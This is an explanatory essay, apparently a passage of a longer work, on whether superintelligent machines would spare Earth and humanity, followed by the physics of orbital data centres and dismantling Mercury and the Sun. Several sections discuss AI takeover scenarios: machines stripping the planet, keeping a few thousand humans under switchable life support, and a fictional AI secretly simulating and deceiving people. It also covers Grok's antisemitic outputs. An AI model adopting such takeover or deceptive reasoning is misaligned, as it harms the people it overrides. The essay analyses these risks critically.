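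A few million people survive, some in the asteroid belt and others in a society called the Immunity on the moons of the outer planets. They watch for outbreaks and stamp them out, and the Immunity hopes to move to a cleaner planetary system, according to the Publishers Weekly review of *Bloom*. The survivors can't bargain with the mycora or shame them into stopping, but they don't have to outwit an intelligent enemy. Barriers work even if nobody understands the mycora, which do badly in some places, such as Earth's polar regions, for unknown reasons.

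The ending undoes this contrast. A ship's crew is deciding whether to set off a reaction on the Sun that would probably sterilise the whole growth, and perhaps the outer planets as well, when some mycora break through the hull and take human shape. The Bactra Review's *Bloom* reports that billions of people are living inside the growth, and that the devouring spores were a mistake, which one of these people explains how to avoid. The review complains that this doesn't fit the novel's premises. The twist is convenient, but it also gives the crew a problem that real survivors might face, since they nearly killed billions of people to destroy what they thought was a mould.

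### How much warning people get

People in *Bloom* had time only to flee, and most didn't manage it, while *Accelerando* leaves time for an election, mainly because the machines double at different speeds. A replicator weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, would need 132 doublings to reach the mass of Earth, twice as many as a 100-tonne factory would. But if it doubled every hour and nothing slowed it down, it would get there in five and a half days, while a factory that doubled every year would take 66 years.

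However fast a replicator doubles, it does most of its damage at the end. Ten doublings before it has used up the planet, it has used less than a thousandth of it. People who noticed the loss at that point would have ten hours left if the replicator doubled every hour, or ten years if it doubled every year. The survivors in "Autofac" have an advantage because they find the seeds while most of the Earth is still untouched, but they have no way to collect the seeds that have already flown off in every direction.

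The machines in *The Medusa Chronicles* could presumably have moved much faster than they did. They chose their five-century deadline and could have changed their minds at any time. Celestia invites people one at a time instead of setting a deadline, so they each learn about her plans from Celestia herself, who wants them to accept.

### What survives, and what might have prevented it

Some people survive in all of these stories, because a story needs characters, but the rest of the biosphere does much worse. Except for the survivors in *Ra*, who rebuild a planet, the characters rarely save much more than themselves. Celestia preserves nearly all of humanity but gives it grass and trees only within the game.

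More concern for people would have helped in *The Medusa Chronicles*, where the machines have too little. In *Bloom*, the spores have no mind that could feel concern, at least until the last chapters. The machine in "Friendship is Optimal" already has plenty, but it needs an accurate idea of what people value and a way for them to correct it. Concern would help least in *Accelerando*. If one of the Vile Offspring grew fond of people and gave up its claim to Saturn, the others would take Saturn instead. To prevent that, it would have to impose a rule on all of them and enforce it against competitors who had grown by ignoring rules. Ordinary people might have been able to do that themselves, but only before Economics 2.0 left them behind.

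## The view that machines will want to keep Earth and its life

"Preservation" can mean keeping the biosphere, keeping some human beings, or leaving people free to run their own lives, and an argument for one of these may not support the others. Celestia saves nearly every human being but destroys every forest. A machine could also look after the forests and get rid of the people who cut them down. Bernal's human zoo would keep both the planet and the people on it, but the people would be exhibits, not free to run their own lives.

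People who expect machines to preserve Earth and its life think the machines will need living things, find them interesting, value the information in them, or worry about the consequences of destroying them.

### Machines that need a cool planet

James Lovelock, an English chemist and inventor, is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps Earth fit for life. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicts that electronic beings will develop from today's AI and soon become thousands, then millions, of times more intelligent than people. He calls them cyborgs, though they contain no flesh. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract adapted from the book, Lovelock (2020) predicts that cyborgs and people will not go to war, because the cyborgs will need the organic world to keep the planet cool.

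Earth's average surface temperature is about 15°C, and Lovelock, in *Gaia's Fever*, puts the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at 47°C. Computer chips routinely run hotter than that, but Lovelock thinks warming would run away once the sea surface reached the forties. A warmer sea puts more water vapour into the air, the vapour traps heat, and the heat evaporates more water. The ocean would eventually turn into supercritical steam, which is neither quite liquid nor quite gas and dissolves rock. Hydrogen would escape into space, and Earth would end up like Venus, with a surface where no data centre could survive.

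Living things help to keep the Earth from overheating by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The chalk cliffs of southern England are made of the shells of tiny sea organisms that did this. Plants also cool their surroundings directly. In the NZ Herald, Lovelock compares a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which stays cooler by evaporating water. He believes silicon life could not keep this cooling system going alone.

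The Sun is brightening too slowly for machines to need forests' help urgently. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Lovelock's figure of a 20% increase over 3.5 billion years, which averages about 0.006% per million years. Lovelock considers it very unlikely that the whole surface will reach 47°C in the imaginable future. He worries more about accidents. He thinks Earth could probably withstand 5 or even 10 degrees of warming, but an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption might then kill so much life that the survivors couldn't bring the carbon dioxide back down.

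The argument also assumes that the biosphere reliably regulates Earth's temperature. In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson showed how this might work with Daisyworld, a simulated planet under a brightening sun. Black daisies, which absorb heat, thrive while the planet is cold and warm it up. White daisies, which reflect heat, take over as it gets hotter and cool it down. The temperature stays fairly steady without any daisy intending it. Watson later doubted that every living planet regulates itself in this way. He suggested that complex life could evolve here only because the climate stayed stable, so creatures like us would find a stable climate in our past even if it was due to luck. If he is right, a machine that depended on Earth's climate should build a backup. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* reports that Lovelock's machines would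 probably use other ways of cooling the planet too, and the better those worked, the less the machines would need the trees.

The machines might not need people. The London Review of Books' reviewer remarks that it isn't clear humans help Gaia to control the climate. Plankton and forests do most of the cooling, while people warm the planet by burning coal. A machine that wanted a cool planet would have good reason to keep the plankton and stop people from running coal power stations.

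Lovelock's temperature argument also applies only to machines that stay on Earth. A computer on an asteroid doesn't need Earth's oceans to be cool. Machines that stay are the most likely to compete with us for land, so it would help if they at least had a reason to protect the climate. But the argument gives machines that have moved into space no reason not to come back for Earth's rock.

Lovelock does not expect the arrangement to last either. He says that the machines will need us "initially at least", and hopes that people and the rest of organic life can have a peaceful retirement during the first stage of the change. He expects the new age to end nearly four billion years of biological life on Earth, and he wonders whether the final aim of intelligence is to turn the whole cosmos into information. In the meantime, the machines would think so much faster than we do that we would seem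 to them as slow as plants. He suggests that they might put living people on show, as Kew Gardens does with plants for Londoners, and recommends that we get used to thinking of ourselves as pets.

### An interesting species

Elon Musk hopes that machines will keep people because we are worth watching. When he launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he said its safety plan was to make an AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Musk's reasoning that such an AI would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not".

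Musk gave a better version of the argument in *Elon Musk*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain a minuscule number of extra robots or solar cells and lose the chance to see how people develop. This rightly compares what the machine would gain with what it would lose. A curious machine would learn almost nothing from one more identical robot, but it could keep learning from human history, which is unique and unfinished.

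Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely benefit. A curious machine might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer, as a control group. It might also lose interest. He points out that scientists have occasionally set up colonies of contented rats, but once they knew what happened, they went back to testing how long rats would swim before drowning. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everybody, vaporise the originals and run simplified simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life. Then it would take Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

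Patel objected that humans may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn us into. When Musk answered that robots would all be the same, Patel said the AI could make a million different kinds. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, adds that Musk compares humanity only with dull alternatives. A machine that wanted the most interesting universe possible would compare us with everything else it could make. A machine that wanted above all to understand the universe might even prefer a simpler one, since it could settle where humanity is going by preventing any further development.

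These replies are strongest if curiosity is the machine's only motive. A naturalist who loves beetles doesn't want to replace the Amazon with the most fascinating object that would fit in the same space, because the naturalist is attached to the beetles as well as curious about them. Musk's argument doesn't explain how a machine would acquire that attachment.

Alexander also doubts that anyone knows how to make a curious machine. Developers would reward an AI for acting curious, and it might find lost Mayan cities or send probes to Neptune's moons. But its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system to be sure it had missed nothing. Or it might have learned to value complexity as information theory measures it, in which case it would prefer random noise to people. Printed English carries roughly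 one bit of information per letter, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before, while letters picked at random carry 4.7 bits, so the machine would value a page of gibberish more than a page of *Hamlet*.

xAI has already had trouble of this kind with its AI model Grok. According to If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, the company told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. That doesn't show what a superintelligence would want, but it does show how far the result can be from what a developer asked for. The same page argues that success would be fatal too, because happy, healthy and free people aren't an especially efficient way to produce truths.

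Musk told Patel that people won't control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that Banks's Culture novels are probably the closest fiction has come to a good outcome. Mowshowitz considers the Culture fairly dystopian, because what its people do hardly ever matters. The Business Times' *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?* calls it a paradox that one of the world's most power-hungry tycoons is helping to build a technology that he expects to leave everyone powerless, including himself, perhaps within five years.

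### A record that nobody could rebuild

A machine that was bored with living things might still keep them in case they contained something it needed later. Evolution has been running on Earth for around four billion years, and most of what it produced has left no trace except in the creatures alive now. Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter to future AIs, points out that meaningful information seems rare in the observable universe and abundant on Earth. A machine that expects to know much more later should hesitate to destroy something it can't replace, since if it waits, it can still dismantle the planet later.

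One reply is that the machine could scan the biosphere first. This would be easy if DNA were enough. Suppose there are ten million species of animals, plants and fungi, with an average of a billion letters of DNA each. Each letter takes two bits, so one genome per species comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ bits. If a bit takes a hundred atoms, as Moravec assumed, the stored genomes would weigh less than a tenth of a milligram in total.

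Such a library would leave out most of what makes up a biosphere, including the differences between individual elephants and anything young elephants learn from old ones. Even the DNA would be hard to use without a living cell to read it. Recording every atom would avoid these gaps but take far more material. Earth's living things weigh about two trillion tonnes, including water. If each of their atoms took 100 bits to describe, the record would weigh tens of thousands of times as much as they do. Keeping the biosphere itself would therefore take less material than making a complete record of it.

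This doesn't protect the planet, because even that enormous record would use only about a hundred-thousandth of Earth's mass, and a machine able to make it could use the rest for something else. The record would also be a snapshot, showing what every whale was doing on the day of the scan but not what whales would evolve into. To find that out, a machine might have to simulate the ocean in such detail that keeping the real one would be simpler.

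The machine could also keep a small living sample. Ten thousand people who doubled their number every 25 years would reach 8 billion in about 500 years, so a machine could restore the human population from a group that size. Ecosystems are harder to preserve in a small sample. By a common rule of thumb in ecology, the number of species in a habitat rises with roughly the fourth root of its area, so a reserve on 1% of the land would eventually hold only about a third of the species. A machine could save more of them by tending the plants and treating sick animals, but its records of the reserve would then reflect its own intervention as much as nature.

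In Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), visitors who value information above everything else do great damage without intending to. The Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploads and machines, arrives at a backward colony and drops telephones from the sky. Anyone who picks one up can have whatever they like in return for a story or idea that is new to the Festival. The people ask for wealth, weapons and youth, and their society collapses within weeks. The Festival collects the stories and ideas but has no reason to protect the colony that supplied them.

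### Letters to future machines

Some people have put the case to the machines directly. Alexey Turchin, a writer on the risk of human extinction, published *Message to Any Future AI* on the internet for any future AI to read, whoever built it and whatever its goals. He wants to persuade even a "paperclip maximizer", a machine that cares only about making paperclips, that it would do better to keep people alive. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023), which the economist James Miller wrote with three colleagues, takes the same approach. Chakrabarti's letter is a revision of that appeal, intended for inclusion in the texts on which developers train AI. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller puts humanity's chance of survival between 10 and 40% and thinks our best hope is that even a misaligned machine will see some practical benefit in keeping us.

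The letters suggest several such benefits. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* offers people as a second pair of eyes, who might notice mistakes to which the machine was blind. Chakrabarti warns that the machine's designers may have hidden a trap in its mind, or that another group may have built a rival that shares human values and is keeping quiet. The machine might also be in a simulation that its designers are running to see how it behaves. And it might one day meet aliens who want to know what became of its makers. Turchin told proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) that alien AIs would judge ours by its past conduct. (Some writers go further and suggest that other civilisations might pay for our survival.)

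Even if these possibilities are unlikely, they could give a machine a reason to spare Earth. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If a machine already had the rest, and thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody would destroy it for taking Earth's share, it would expect to lose more than it gained.

A clever reader can turn most of these warnings into arguments for the opposite side. In the comments on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, one reader goes through the letter in the role of a machine that doesn't care about humanity. A longer rebuttal on the same forum, LessWrong, raises the possibility that people are the ones being tested, in a simulation that AIs are running to find out if we would enslave machines. The aliens might also be machines that escaped from their own makers and would sympathise. If one-in-a-billion chances count, a machine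 has to weigh every remote possibility on both sides, and nobody can say which side would outweigh the other. The rebuttal also describes a much less remote danger, that people left to themselves might build a competing superintelligence.

One of Chakrabarti's arguments is harder to reverse. A machine that spreads to other stars will have to create agents that it can't supervise, because its orders travel no faster than light. If it spares its own makers, it helps to establish a norm that might protect it from the machines it has made. Unlike the aliens, these are agents the machine can expect to meet. But a norm restrains only those who accept it or fear whoever enforces it. An agent with different goals and a larger fleet might see no reason to follow its maker's example.

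A reader of *Message to Any Future AI* complained that Turchin was plainly determined to argue for human survival whether or not it was in the machine's interest, so his arguments were weak evidence. Turchin answered that he would be just as happy if the AI worked out the arguments for itself. That is a fair answer, since a machine can check an argument without trusting whoever made it. He also explained that he was writing to a young AI, more intelligent than people but still improving and not yet all-powerful. Such a machine has rivals and traps to fear, but it has less reason to be careful as it grows stronger. The letters might therefore only postpone its decision about human survival, though that could be valuable if people used the time to make the machine care about them.

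Even a machine that accepted every argument in the letters wouldn't have to keep billions of people. The LessWrong rebuttal proposes sterilising Earth and keeping a few thousand people in a space habitat, where the machine could switch off the life support if they caused trouble. This would meet nearly every practical reason for keeping humans, but we would lose both the planet and our freedom. Another commenter on the 2023 letter feared that such arguments might reduce the risk of extinction by increasing the risk of great suffering, because nothing in them encourages a machine to give people lives worth living. The letters may still be worth writing if people face extinction, but they would be better with a request for decent treatment as firm as the one for survival.

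### What it might be like to be kept

None of these reasons gives a machine much cause to leave people free. It could have a cool planet, research subjects, records and insurance even if people had no say in anything, and some of these would be easier to get that way.

The Eschaton, the superintelligence in *Singularity Sky*, is unusual because it takes away people's homes but leaves them most of their freedom. In a single day, without warning, it moves about nine-tenths of Earth's population to planets scattered across a wide region of space. Its one main rule afterwards is that nobody may use time travel in a way that could prevent it from coming into existence, and it destroys civilisations that try. Otherwise, people can govern themselves however they like. The New Republic, where much of the story begins, is a repressive monarchy with secret police, and the Eschaton doesn't interfere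 until the Republic's navy plans a voyage that comes too close to time travel. An engineer who secretly works for the Eschaton then sabotages the ships.

A machine that protected people's welfare more closely would have overthrown the New Republic. The Eschaton doesn't care how people live, so it allows both their freedom and their secret police. But its rule protects its own origins, which lie in the human past. It therefore needs human history to have happened, but doesn't necessarily need humanity to have a future.

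In Poul Anderson's *Genesis* (2000), Earth has a more attentive keeper, a machine mind called Gaia. The main story takes place about a billion years from now, when humans are long extinct and machine minds have spread through the galaxy. The brightening Sun will soon make Earth uninhabitable, much as Lovelock feared. The other minds could save the planet, but Gaia argues for letting it die. One of them suspects that she is hiding something and sends an investigator, Wayfarer, who carries the upload of a long-dead engineer named Christian Brannock.

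Gaia turns out to have been simulating human histories to see how people would fare if events had gone differently. The people in the simulations are conscious and can suffer, and they don't know that she can end their world at any time. She has also secretly brought back living humans on the real Earth. By most of the standards in this section, Gaia is an excellent conservator. She has kept the biosphere going for ages, she finds humanity endlessly interesting, and she has recovered a species everyone else thought was lost. But she hasn't told the people she brought back why they are there, or that she has been arguing against saving their planet.

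## Whether space suits machines better than Earth does

Bernal, Moravec and Rees all expected advanced minds to do better in space than on Earth, and since 2025 several companies have been testing a small version of the idea by putting AI chips into orbit. Whether the three thinkers are right depends on where in space the machines go and what they are short of.

### What a computer needs

A computer needs energy, a way to get rid of heat, material for repairs and new parts, short distances for its signals, and shelter from radiation. Earth does well on everything except energy. Air and water carry heat away, and mines, factories and technicians are close by. A signal at the speed of light can reach the far side of the planet in about 0.07 seconds, and the atmosphere and magnetic field stop most of the fast particles that would damage a chip. But a solar panel in a good desert gets only about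 a seventh of the sunlight it would get in space, because of night, cloud and slanting light.

Signal delay is easy to overlook because it hardly matters on Earth. A signal from the opposite side of the asteroid belt can take 45 minutes to arrive, and a chip that performs a billion steps a second would complete 2.7 trillion of them in that time. Machines spread that widely could share a goal, but they couldn't think as one mind, and each would have to act on outdated information.

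| Place | Sunlight (W/m²) | Temperature of a panel facing the Sun | Energy to lift 1 kg free of local gravity | Signal time to Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good desert site on Earth | 200 on average | | 63 MJ | under 0.1 s |
| Low Earth orbit | 1,361 | 331 K | no local material | under 0.1 s |
| Moon | 1,361 by day | 331 K | 2.8 MJ | 1.3 s |
| Venus | 2,600 | 389 K | 54 MJ | 2–14 min |
| Mercury | 9,100 | 532 K | 9 MJ | 5–12 min |
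| Asteroid belt | 187 | 201 K | under 0.2 MJ | 14–31 min |
| Neptune's distance | 1.5 | 60 K | about 1 MJ or less (icy moons and dwarf planets) | 4 hours |
| Surface of the Sun | 63 million | | 191,000 MJ | 8 min |

Bardi gives the desert figure for the best sites. The other figures follow from distance and gravity, and the temperatures are for a flat black panel in open space that radiates from both sides.

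Solar panels do surprisingly badly in the asteroid belt, where each would collect slightly less energy than it would in the Sahara. A machine would get more power from each panel by moving towards the Sun. The Moon also looks like a better site than its small role in these stories suggests. It has about thirty times the mass of the whole belt and is close enough to Earth for a conversation by radio.

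### Getting rid of heat in orbit

The most detailed published plan for computing in orbit comes from Google. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes satellites that orbit above the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. According to the paper, a solar panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at a middling latitude on the ground. The satellites would carry Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and use the power in orbit, which avoids the old problem of sending it down to Earth.

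Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Space is cold, but a vacuum is also a good insulator, which is why a Thermos flask works. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law says how fast:

*P* = *εσAT*⁴

*P* is the power radiated, *A* the area of the surface, *T* its temperature in kelvin, *σ* a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and *ε* a number up to 1 that measures how well the surface radiates. A surface with *ε* = 1 at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, radiates 459 watts per square metre. A 1 GW data centre, the size of a large new campus on the ground, would therefore need 2.2 square kilometres of radiating surface, or 1.1 square kilometres of flat panel, because a panel radiates from both faces.

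Published estimates differ by more than this, partly because they count differently. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) gives about 13,000 square feet per megawatt, or 1.2 square kilometres per gigawatt. That is almost exactly the area a two-sided panel at 300 K would need if it radiated 90% as much heat as a perfect radiator. Information Age's *Pings in space* puts a radiator's output at around 300 watts per square metre, which works out to 3.3 square kilometres per gigawatt.

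All these areas are large, but so is the area of solar panels needed. At the efficiency Google's researchers assume for an existing satellite, generating 1 GW takes about 3.7 square kilometres of panels, so the radiators wouldn't dominate the design. They could also be smaller if they ran hotter, because the heat they give off rises with the fourth power of temperature. At 350 K they could be little more than half the size. Moving the heat from the chips to the radiators is harder. According to Information Age, a TPU can give off more than 100,000 watts per square metre, so the cooling system has to spread that heat over more than 300 times the chip's area. Computing in orbit is still possible, but cooling makes it heavier and more expensive.

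### What has flown

Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, in November 2025 and ran one of Google's AI models on it. Google launched the prototype for Project Suncatcher, its research programme on orbital computing, on 1 October 2026. According to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), the satellite is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs, which can run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) puts the limit at about 20 minutes and adds that only one chip can run at once. The solar panels supply around a kilowatt, enough to run a small electric heater.

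At the end of October, Project Suncatcher's prototype satellite generated a haiku about being in space. Travis Beals, who leads the project, called this the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026). The response shows that the chips survived the launch and a few weeks in orbit, but it is little evidence of whether thousands of them could run continuously for five years.

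SpaceX's plans are much larger, but it has not yet launched any of the satellites. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorised the company to launch up to one million satellites as orbital data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. One million would be about 59 times the number of satellites the European Space Agency counted in orbit when SpaceX applied. Elon Musk has promised a first launch in late 2027. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026) reports that each satellite would use 175 kilowatts on average. One million of them would use 175 gigawatts, about three times the average draw of all the data centres on Earth in 2025. Six days after the decision, Nvidia unveiled a version of its latest AI computer redesigned for space with SpaceX, as Jewett (2026) reported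 in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*.

### What the engineers dispute

Launch cost is the main obstacle. Google's researchers compare it with the price of electricity by dividing the cost of launching a satellite by the power it supplies over its lifetime. One of SpaceX's current internet satellites weighs 575 kg, generates an estimated 28 kW and lasts five years. At the price of $3,600 a kilogram that the researchers use for a reusable rocket today, the calculation is:

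$3,600 × 575 / (28 × 5) ≈ $14,800 per kilowatt per year

American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 for a kilowatt of power for a year. At $200 a kilogram, the launch cost would fall to about $800, which is within that range. This is a generous comparison, because it sets the launch alone against the whole electricity bill and leaves out the cost of building the satellite. (Current prices are also uncertain. The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space* gives $1,500 to $2,900 a kilogram.)

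The researchers think the launch price could fall to $200 a kilogram by about 2035. SpaceX's price has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. If that trend continued from the Falcon Heavy rocket's $1,800 a kilogram, the price would reach $200 after about ten more doublings. SpaceX would have to launch some 370,000 tonnes, which would take 1,800 flights of its new rocket, Starship, at about 180 a year. Starship has never flown more than five times in a year, according to Cybernews' *Google AI chips in space face a launch cost test* (2026). Beals told WXXI News that he didn't expect computing in space to become cheaper than on Earth within five years.

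These prices are a much better guide to the next decade than to what a superintelligence would pay. Rockets are expensive mostly because people build, check and replace them. Google's researchers estimate that the cost of fuel sets a minimum launch price of about $8 a kilogram. At that price, launching a kilowatt would cost about $33 a year. Machines that built and reused their own rockets might get close to that minimum.

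Engineers also disagree about how long the hardware would last. Google plans for five years, while Rick Ward, the founder of a company that makes small computers for satellites, told Saxena's audience that machines with few moving parts could run for decades. Hardware that lasted 20 years instead of five would cut the launch cost per year to a quarter, but its chips would be badly out of date by the end. A technician on Earth can replace a faulty chip, but Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told WXXI News that such work is ten or perhaps a hundred times as costly and complex in orbit.

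Radiation seems to be a smaller problem than one might expect, at least for some uses. Google's researchers fired protons at a TPU and its host computer, and the memory began to malfunction only after 2,000 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation), nearly three times the dose they expect over five years in orbit. Silent errors, in which a particle flips a bit and the chip keeps computing with the wrong value, were more troublesome. They occurred about once every 17 rad, which in orbit would be about nine times a year for each chip. That rate is tolerable for answering questions, since it would affect only about one answer in three million. But training a new model requires many chips to work on one calculation for weeks, and a cluster of 10,000 would have a silent error every six minutes. The researchers say this needs more study.

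The designs differ most in how they connect the chips. Google would fly 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central one, with neighbours as little as 100 metres apart, because a laser link can carry far more data over a short distance. SpaceX's satellites would be too far apart to share work effectively, according to The Vanguard USA, though each could still handle queries by itself. Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, would string the computers along a tether in a single structure of 2 to 20 megawatts, and they calculate how micrometeoroid strikes would set it moving. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes putting chips, solar cells and radiators in the same panels, half a metre apart, which is close enough for copper wire to replace the lasers. It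 is too early to say which design will work best, but a large superintelligence in orbit would need one that lets distant chips work closely together.

### Asteroids and Venus

The asteroid belt's advantage is metal that takes little energy to launch. Lifting a kilogram off Earth for good takes at least 63 megajoules. From Ceres, the largest body in the belt, it takes 0.13, and from a small asteroid almost nothing. Bardi lists iron, nickel and manganese among the likely products. But a factory there would need seven times the solar panel area of one near Earth, and the asteroids supplying its ore are usually at least hundreds of thousands of kilometres apart. It would make more sense for machines to mine the belt and send the metal closer to the Sun, where they would do their computing.

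Venus gets nearly twice Earth's sunlight and has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide with about 1.3 × 10²⁰ kg of carbon in it, some 200,000 times as much as all the living things on Earth. Carbon is useful for strong, light structures. However, the surface is at about 735 K under 90 times Earth's air pressure, and the clouds block most of the light. To keep a computer at 300 K there, a refrigerator would have to push heat uphill into the hotter surroundings. Even a perfect one would use

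(735 − 300) / 300 = 1.45

watts for every watt of heat it removed, so the machine would spend more on cooling than on thinking. Computers could float high in the clouds, where the temperature is mild, if they could stand the sulphuric acid. They could also stay in orbit and use the planet as a quarry, but lifting material from Venus takes almost as much energy as lifting it from Earth.

### Dismantling Mercury

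Mercury is rich in metal, its gravity is weak enough that a kilogram needs only 9 megajoules to escape, and sunlight there is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, chose it as the source of material for a Dyson swarm in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), which examines how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies. They use what they call exploratory engineering, asking what known physics allows and what future engineers might plausibly achieve. They assume that people will be able to copy anything nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and that any task people can perform can be fully automated.

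Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the surface and throw rock into space with electromagnetic launchers. Other machines turn the rock into mirrors and generators, which orbit the Sun and send their power back to Mercury, where it pays for more mining. The calculation rests on five assumptions:

1. A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches Mercury as useful power.
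2. The first energy source is the square kilometre of panels.
3. A tenth of the power goes into lifting material, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost.
4. Each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors.
5. Half of the planet is suitable for making them.

On these figures, the first panels supply 3 GW, enough to lift about 33 kilograms a second, or 5 million tonnes in five years. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, so half of this material would make about 670 square kilometres of collector. Once the new collectors are working, the total area doubles every eight or nine months. Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the loss in the last four years. Armstrong and Sandberg say the details matter little as long as the feedback works, because with exponential growth it takes only a few rounds of mining and building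 to dismantle the planet.

Space suits machines better than Earth does for energy supply, but not for getting rid of heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critique of the paper, remarks that exploratory engineering is fun but easy to criticise, and heat is the obvious place to start. Lifting Mercury's material away takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If this is only a tenth of the energy used, the rest is 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. Machines that released all of the rest as heat on Mercury over four years would have to shed 1.7 billion watts from every square metre of the planet. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the surface would then glow at about 13,000 K, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Keeping it below 1,000 K, which is still hot enough to melt aluminium, would stretch the work to about 120,000 years.

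The machines could do much better than this by processing the rock in space, where there is room for radiators. Launchers that wasted only a tenth of their power would produce about 0.6 megajoules of heat per kilogram on average, and rock thrown out some 600 degrees hotter than it started would carry that heat away. So the timetable of a few decades isn't absurd, but it depends on very efficient launchers and on doing almost nothing on the planet except launching rock. Armstrong and Sandberg also raise the problem of cooling Mercury's core as the machines reach it. A more cautious conclusion is that the job would take between decades and many thousands of years, limited by how fast the machines could get rid of heat rather than by how much sunlight they could collect.

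### Using the Sun's own matter

A swarm would use the Sun's light without altering the Sun, but some people who expect superintelligence think the machines would go on to take the Sun apart, perhaps within 10,000 years. The Sun has nearly all the mass in the solar system, and the physicist Seth Lloyd has shown that a computer's energy, most of which is in its mass, limits how many steps it can perform each second. On this view the Sun also wastes fuel. It turns more than 4 million tonnes of matter into light every second, and machines that plan far ahead might prefer to keep the hydrogen and burn it slowly over trillions of years.

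The obstacle is gravity. With *G* for the gravitational constant and *M* and *R* for the Sun's mass and radius, lifting a kilogram from the surface takes

*GM*/*R* = 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules

This is about 21,000 times as much as on Mercury. If machines caught all the Sun's light and used it for nothing else, they could lift 2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms a second, or an Earth's mass every 94 years. The whole Sun would take about 31 million years. (Material near the centre needs more energy, but the Sun's own heat already supplies some of what is needed, and the two corrections roughly cancel out.)

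To finish sooner, machines could fuse some of the hydrogen they lifted from the Sun. Fusing a kilogram releases about 6 × 10¹⁴ joules, enough to lift more than 3,000 other kilograms, so they would need little fuel. The main problem would be heat. Finishing in 10,000 years would take around 3,000 times the Sun's present output. A sphere the size of Earth's orbit would have to glow at nearly 3,000 K to shed that much power, and Earth would not survive inside it. The machines would therefore have to work at temperatures that melt almost every known material, or form a swarm far larger than Earth's orbit. They would also need a reason to hurry, since the Sun already fuses hydrogen without maintenance and a complete swarm would catch nearly all the energy it produces.

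The Sun is an even worse substitute for rock. Elements heavier than helium make up only a little over 1% of its mass. Machines using all the Sun's light would need about 7,000 years to extract an Earth's mass of these elements from it, but only about a week to collect enough energy to take Earth apart. The Sun's enormous mass would therefore do little to protect Earth from a machine that needed silicon and iron.

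### The cold outer system

Low temperatures have one advantage that could draw advanced machines outwards. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature at which the computer sheds its heat. At 300 K, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 60 K, the temperature of a panel at Neptune's distance, it is five times lower, so the same energy could power five times as many erasures.

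Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. An H100 draws about 700 watts and performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation uses some 240 million times the minimum energy for erasing a single bit. Each operation involves many bits, perhaps thousands, but the chip still uses tens of thousands of times the minimum. Its designers could gain far more by improving the chip on Earth than by moving it to Neptune. Machines might also use reversible computing, which erases hardly any information, and Landauer's limit applies only to the information they erase.

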